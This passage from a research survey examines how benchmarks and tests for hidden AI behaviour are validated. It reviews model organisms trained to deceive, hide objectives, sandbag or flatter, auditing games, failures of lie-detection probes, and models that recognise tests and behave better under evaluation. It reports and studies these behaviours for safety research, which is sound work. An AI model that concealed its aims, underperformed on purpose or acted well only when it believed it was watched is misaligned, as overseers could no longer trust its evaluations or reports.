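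log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, they found that difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon is in units that people understand, but it still comes from a benchmark of 228 automatically scored tasks. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measured time and relied on an expert's estimate.

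Results outside the laboratory would be a closer equivalent to lifespan. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* calls agreement with such results criterion validity, and compares commonsense benchmarks with how useful models are in practice. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict what happens when a company changes something, includes a similar check. It compares the benchmark's ranking of 12 models with a ranking based on 33 real changes. The rankings correlated at 0.92, but with so few models and changes, the lower end of the 95% interval was 0.50. The researchers fixed the criteria for agreement before running the benchmark, but specified the set of 33 changes after seeing its results.

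Such a check only compares existing models, so it has the same limits as other correlations. A stronger design would change some models, by giving them practice or a new harness, and test whether the changes that raise a benchmark score also improve the real predictions. This would correspond to trial-level surrogacy in medicine. It would also show what a company gains from a higher score, but only for that kind of work. Programming, medicine and science would each need their own outcome, and there is no agreed way to combine these into one measure of capability.

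### Holding out a kind of change

Researchers could also use some kinds of change to models to choose a benchmark's questions, then test the benchmark with a kind they held out. This proposal adapts the novel intervention test for ageing predictors. In published work, Zhu holds out a benchmark, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune the models, and Singh assigns exposure, but none holds out a kind of change while selecting questions.

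Suppose a team has four groups of candidate questions and measures how each group's average score responds to four changes. The figures, in percentage points, are invented.

| Question group | Ten times more computation | Removal of the relevant knowledge | Leaked answers | Format practice (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12 | −15 | +4 | +1 |
| B | +14 | −13 | +3 | +12 |
| C | +11 | −12 | +18 | +2 |
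| D | +2 | −3 | +2 | 0 |

The team looks only at the first three changes and keeps a group if its score rises by at least 10 points with more computation, falls by at least 10 when the knowledge is missing, and rises by no more than 5 when answers leak. Groups A and B qualify. If they are the same size, the benchmark rises by 13 points with more computation, falls by 14 when the knowledge is missing, and rises by 3.5 when answers leak. These figures look good because the team chose the questions to produce them.

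The benchmark does less well on the held-out change, format practice, which raises the score by 6.5 points. That is half as much as a tenfold increase in computation, so a developer could get a large apparent improvement with little effort. The questions in group B are at fault. If the team removes them, the remaining questions will respond well to all four changes, but format practice will have been used to select those questions, so the team needs a fifth kind of change, perhaps a new harness, for the next test.

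Related changes have to stay together, as with drugs that share a mechanism. If the team used a leak in the selection, a reworded version of that leak would not count as held out. Repeating the test on 50 models would not add a new kind of change. There are few distinct kinds, and even five passes on five independent kinds would leave the upper bound on the failure rate at 45%, as for an ageing clock.

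## Testing measures of hidden behaviour on AI models built to show it

Researchers also want to know whether an AI model deceives its users or pursues a hidden aim, but these properties are latent. On a common definition, a model lies when it states something it believes to be false, and nobody can observe what a model believes. A false answer could be a lie, a mistake, or a habit from training with no belief behind it. Good behaviour is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim, since a model with one would have reason to behave well most of the time.

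Researchers can test a measure of hidden behaviour by training a model to have that behaviour. They confirm by independent means that the model has it, then apply the measure to both the altered model and an unaltered copy. A good measure should detect the behaviour only in the altered model. A stricter test adds another copy that has had the same amount of extra training on harmless material, because a measure may respond to any extra training. Researchers usually call the altered models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study.

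### Randomised networks and image explanations

An early test of this kind removed a property instead of adding one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a neural network to its answer. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned about birds, so a map that explains why it recognised a bird should change completely.

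Maps from two common methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely did, however many layers the team randomised. The Guided maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network. People had trusted such maps partly because they looked sensible.

In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them, and trained it to more than 95% accuracy on those images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. For some other methods, the result depended on how the team compared the maps. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline stayed visible after the team randomised several layers, but the signs of the map's values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, soon lost all correlation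 with the originals.

Later work questioned the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results depend on how researchers randomise the weights, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they also depend on the images. The second paper used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so it was clear which object each map should highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed. It may have failed earlier partly because the images contained a single object, and an outline of that object is also roughly what a good explanation would highlight.

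Researchers still use the randomisation test, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The test can reject a method that ignores the network, but a method that computed meaningless noise from the weights would pass. The two-object images are a stricter test because the right answer is known, and altered language models extend testing against a known answer to behaviour.

### Auditing games

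In an auditing game, one team hides a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use in training, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the aim. Their methods included searching the data, trying unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the aim.

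This suggests that access matters, but only one team was in the restricted group, so skill or luck could also explain the difference. All four teams investigated the same altered model, so the game could not measure how often a team would report a hidden aim in a model that had none. A second game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), used models trained to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Ten detection methods failed to identify these models reliably.

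People cannot replay such a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI investigator instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on example conversations and others on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, with either supervised fine-tuning, which uses only examples of good concealment, or KTO, which also penalises confessions.

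The investigator can always chat with the model, and the team gives the investigator one other tool at a time. After each investigation, the investigator lists ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, from many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, from many generated prompts | 53.2% |
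| Forcing the opening words of a reply, from many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The investigator's success depended as much on how the team trained the models as on the tool. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the latter group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped somewhat on the easiest group, but on average they lowered the success rate on models trained with KTO.

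These rates count only correct guesses. If the investigator submitted the same ten guesses for every model, and they covered three of the 14 behaviours, it would succeed 21% of the time without detecting anything. Running it on the unaltered Llama model would show how often it names each behaviour when it has not been added. This check matters because models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, which distracted the investigator.

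The team also tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models. Those 12 cover six of the behaviours, which appear in 24 of the models behind the published averages, so nearly half of the benchmark is not fully held out for some of the tools.

### Whether the behaviour is there

Sheshadri and colleagues checked that every altered model showed its behaviour more than the unaltered one did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used a higher standard, chosen before the results were known. An altered model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts, and exceed the rate of the unaltered model, Qwen3-14B, by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven of 13 AuditBench models passed. An auditing tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may be right. This result does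 not carry over directly to the success rates above, which come from models based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

Fine-tuning can also leave traces that reveal a behaviour to someone with no insight into the model's aims. For *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, the research group Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 text completions from document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen. Of these, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or company from the training documents. In a sample of 300 of those mentions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of the unrelated ones described the hidden behaviour as if it were a documented fact. Roughly 3% of all completions therefore revealed the behaviour unprompted.

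In a comment on that post, a team of independent researchers describes a tool that exploits such leaks. It generates many completions and selects those to which the altered model assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. They report an average success rate of 73% on AuditBench, the highest of any tool they know of. But they warn that a future deceptive model would not have documents like the leaked ones in its memory. The tool resembles a mouse predictor that detects an antibiotic found only in treated animals.

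### Training on hundreds of altered models

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built a much larger collection of altered models, 682 in eight categories, and used it to train an adapter. The adapter, a small add-on to a model's weights, makes a model describe its own acquired behaviour when asked. They then attached it to AuditBench models, which had not been used in its training. This is closer to the novel intervention test than tuning a tool on part of the benchmark is.

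The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for the best existing tool, so the adapter's lead may be no more than one percentage point. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their hidden behaviour at least once when asked directly. A copy of the model from the first auditing game revealed 16 of its 52 acquired behaviours with the adapter and two without it, but never described the aim that connected them.

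Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on the two sandbagging models on which the ten earlier methods had failed. It reported sandbagging in 33.0% of replies from these models, but also in 15.8% of replies from AuditBench models that do not sandbag, so a single report only about doubles the odds of sandbagging. The two models were not a strictly held-out test, because the team used a version of the adapter trained on other sandbagging models after finding that this training improved the result on these two.

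### From models told to lie to models trained to lie

Many lie detectors are probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers fit to a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text). Researchers need examples of lies to fit a probe, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie. But the models that worry researchers would lie because of their training, without being told to. Researchers should therefore test a detector fitted to instructed lies on models trained to lie, since the fitting used no lies of that kind.

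A probe can look better than it is when the test changes the topic of the lies but not the way researchers produced them. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted to lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. However, every lie followed a prompt that opened with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe may have detected the invitation rather than the lie.

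Probes often fail on kinds of lies that differ from those in their training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement (0.5 is chance). Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on lies like those they were trained on, but one fell to about 0.28 on other kinds, which means it usually rated the honest statements as more deceptive. All the probes missed sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user against its own knowledge. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reviews what earlier probes had detected instead of lying, including negation, writing style and how probable the text was. A probe that relies on such a feature rates honest statements as more deceptive than lies when the feature occurs with honesty instead.

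In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of the lies a model was told to tell, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary replies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on models told to lie and models trained to lie, and found accuracy near chance in many settings.

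Those poor results may mean that the detectors missed real lies, or that the models were not lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words without any belief about the sky. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed seven families of altered models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. For example, one earlier model was supposed to believe secretly that its user was female, yet in 23% of new situations it assumed the user was male.

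They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One model concludes in its reasoning that the user is a woman and uses feminine endings when it translates her words into French, but says it has no information about her gender when she asks. The team kept only training examples in which the belief appeared in the reasoning, then tested some of the models on situations unlike those examples. On average, the gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases with one underlying model and 78% with another. The models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

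The table compares three detectors on instructed lies and on these trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly labelled honest, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer (method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
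| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC stayed at 0.75, so it still tended to give lies higher scores than honest responses. Much of its failure came from the threshold, which the team had set on ordinary text. An auditor would struggle to correct the threshold in practice, because they would not have labelled lies from the suspect model.

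Cooney and colleagues tested whether the training or the type of lie caused the failures by telling unaltered models to behave like the gender models. The first and third detectors still did poorly, so this type of lie was enough to make them fail. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its weaker result on the altered models.

A fourth detector, a separate language model that reads the suspect model's reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had selected the altered models' training examples for reasoning that revealed the belief, so this detector relied on much the same evidence they had used to establish that the models were lying. Validating a clock with drugs chosen for their effect on it is circular in the same way. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge the problem. It is hard to avoid because proving that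 a model believes something contrary to what it says is itself a form of lie detection.

### Honest mistakes

A lie detector should also not flag an honest model's mistakes. The tests so far give little evidence on this. For instructed lies, Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie. Nearly all the lies were therefore false and nearly all the honest answers true, so a detector that flagged any false statement would have done very well.

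Models trained to hold false beliefs could supply the missing null test. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to accept eight false facts about baking cakes. If such a model believes these facts, it is not lying when it states them, so a lie detector should not respond. Researchers would first have to show that the model believes them, for instance by checking whether it uses them when it plans a recipe. They could then compare it with a model that knows the true facts but has learned to deny them.

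Role-play is harder to classify. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models that play a character who denies facts, and reports failures. A model in character may know that its words are false without intending to deceive anyone, or it may temporarily adopt the character's beliefs. Whether a probe should respond depends on whether it is meant to detect false statements, statements the model believes are false, or an intention to mislead. Researchers need to decide which before they score the probe.

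### Recognising a test

Some training aims to stop a model from scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers do not share. If the measured rate of scheming then falls, the model may have become more honest. It may also have become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. The measured rate combines two rates:

measured rate = a·(rate in recognised tests) + (1 − a)·(rate in tests taken for real use)

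Suppose a model acts deceptively in 2% of the tests it recognises as tests and in 20% of those it mistakes for real use. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is 11%. If training raises that share to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 3.8%, although the model would be just as deceptive in real use.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or underperforming on purpose. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested.

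The researchers intervened on the model's reasoning to make it treat the same situation as a test or as real, because tests in which a model mentions being tested may differ in other ways from those in which it does not. Awareness of a test reduced covert actions, and unawareness increased them. The researchers concluded that they could not rule out that recognising tests partly explained the fall in covert actions.

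However, test recognition is unlikely to explain the whole drop in covert actions. If o3 still acted covertly in at least 13% of the situations it took for real, it would have to recognise about 97% of the tests to produce a measured rate of 0.4% (1 − 0.4/13). That is possible only if it recognises many tests without mentioning it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied that possibility in six models with public weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts to find a direction in each model's activations that separates "You are talking to an AI evaluator" from "You are talking to a real user". At the best layer, this direction distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But a separate language model that read the replies found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. Across prompts,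 the correlation between the internal signal and stated awareness never exceeded 0.19.

That correlation is low partly because the models rarely mentioned a test. In Qwen3-32B, which had the highest correlation, 5.3% of replies showed any sign of awareness, so even a perfect match would give a correlation of only about 0.39. But a random direction reached 0.13 in the same model, so the evidence for a link is still weak. Benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in style and subject, which could account for some of the separation.

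If a model can recognise a test without saying so, editing its written reasoning may leave that recognition in place. Another option is to change the model's internal activations. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations in the direction associated with evaluation, models mentioned being tested more often, so the direction has some influence on what they write. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, created a known case by training a model to behave differently under evaluation, then steered its activations so that it acted as it would in ordinary use. An anti-scheming measure could be tested on such a model, which should look safe under evaluation until steering reveals the hidden behaviour.

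Ordinary training can also make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues followed two Olmo models through training, and in the larger one the share of replies with signs of this awareness rose from 0.9% in the base version to 6.1% in the final version. A study of anti-scheming training therefore needs a control model with the same amount of further training but no rules about scheming. Heidari and colleagues also report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was under evaluation.

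### Whether altered models resemble naturally deceptive ones

All these tests rely on the assumption that a measure which works on altered models would also work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. The best evidence against this assumption comes from Szablewski and colleagues. Besides the false baking facts, they trained models to favour Italian food and to bring up submarines in military conversations. They produced each behaviour with seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the behaviours with four tools that examine a model's activations.

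Detection success varied greatly with the training method, even though the visible behaviour was much the same. No method was consistently the easiest to detect across behaviours, tools and underlying models. The most realistic method, which mixed the behaviour into a stage of the model's original training, often made the behaviour harder to detect. It was usually harder still to detect in models that had learned it by imitating another altered model. A detection rate therefore depends on both the tool and the training method, and nobody knows which method comes closest to how such behaviour would arise by accident.

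Damage from the extra training makes this worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark in which each model follows a known decision rule, for example about whether to buy a car. On average, the quality of the models' conversation had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and a score for how natural their reasoning looked had fallen to 46.7%. Retraining the models on pairs of better and worse answers undid much of the damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more easily the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, revealed its rule. Damage may therefore make altered models unrealistically hard to read with some tools, even though leaked documents make them unrealistically easy to catch.

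Defenders of altered models reply that natural cases cannot replace them. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that researchers often do not know the truth about a natural case and cannot control what else differs. If an auditing tool reports a hidden aim in a commercial model, nobody can check whether the report is correct. Not every test needs a realistic model, either. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes models that should resemble the real case from worst-case models, which only have to be at least as hard a test as the real case. If a tool finds behaviour that a model's makers have hidden as well as they can, it should also find behaviour that arose by accident and is less well hidden.

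Some of the evidence of damage is also disputed. Arcadia Alignment found that one AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. One of the benchmark's developers replied that the team had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, in a different format, and had hardly used the Qwen versions. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic can be expected to follow precise instructions less well. Both are fair answers to the claim that the models are broken, but the second commenter agrees that the hidden behaviours are too conspicuous for a test of auditing.

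The worst-case argument is sound only if altered models are harder to audit than natural ones, and AuditBench's probably are not. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make it easier to audit than one whose behaviour emerged gradually. If so, a tool that fails on altered models is unlikely to do better on natural ones, unless damage from the alteration caused the failure, but success on altered models is weak evidence that a tool will work on natural ones. Altered models also differ from biologists' model organisms, which *on model organisms 1* describes as species found in the wild that researchers chose to represent others. They are closer to knockout mice, from which researchers have removed a gene. Knockouts can show what a gene does, but not how often a disease arises or what form it usually takes.

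Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by varying how they make the models. Wang and colleagues blend an altered model's weights with the original's:

new weights = (1 − q)·original weights + q·altered weights

At q = 0 the model is unaltered, and at q = 1 it has the full effect of the training. The researchers use intermediate values to limit damage, but these values could also be used to test a measure, which should rise as the behaviour becomes stronger. With the seven training methods of Szablewski and colleagues, a team could also test a detector on a novel intervention by tuning it on models from six methods and scoring it once on the seventh. A detector that passed with each method left out in turn would be much less likely to depend on the traces of one procedure. It could still depend on something common to all seven, because in every case researchers chose the behaviour in advance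 and wrote or selected data to produce it. A model that became deceptive by accident would not have been trained on data chosen for that purpose.
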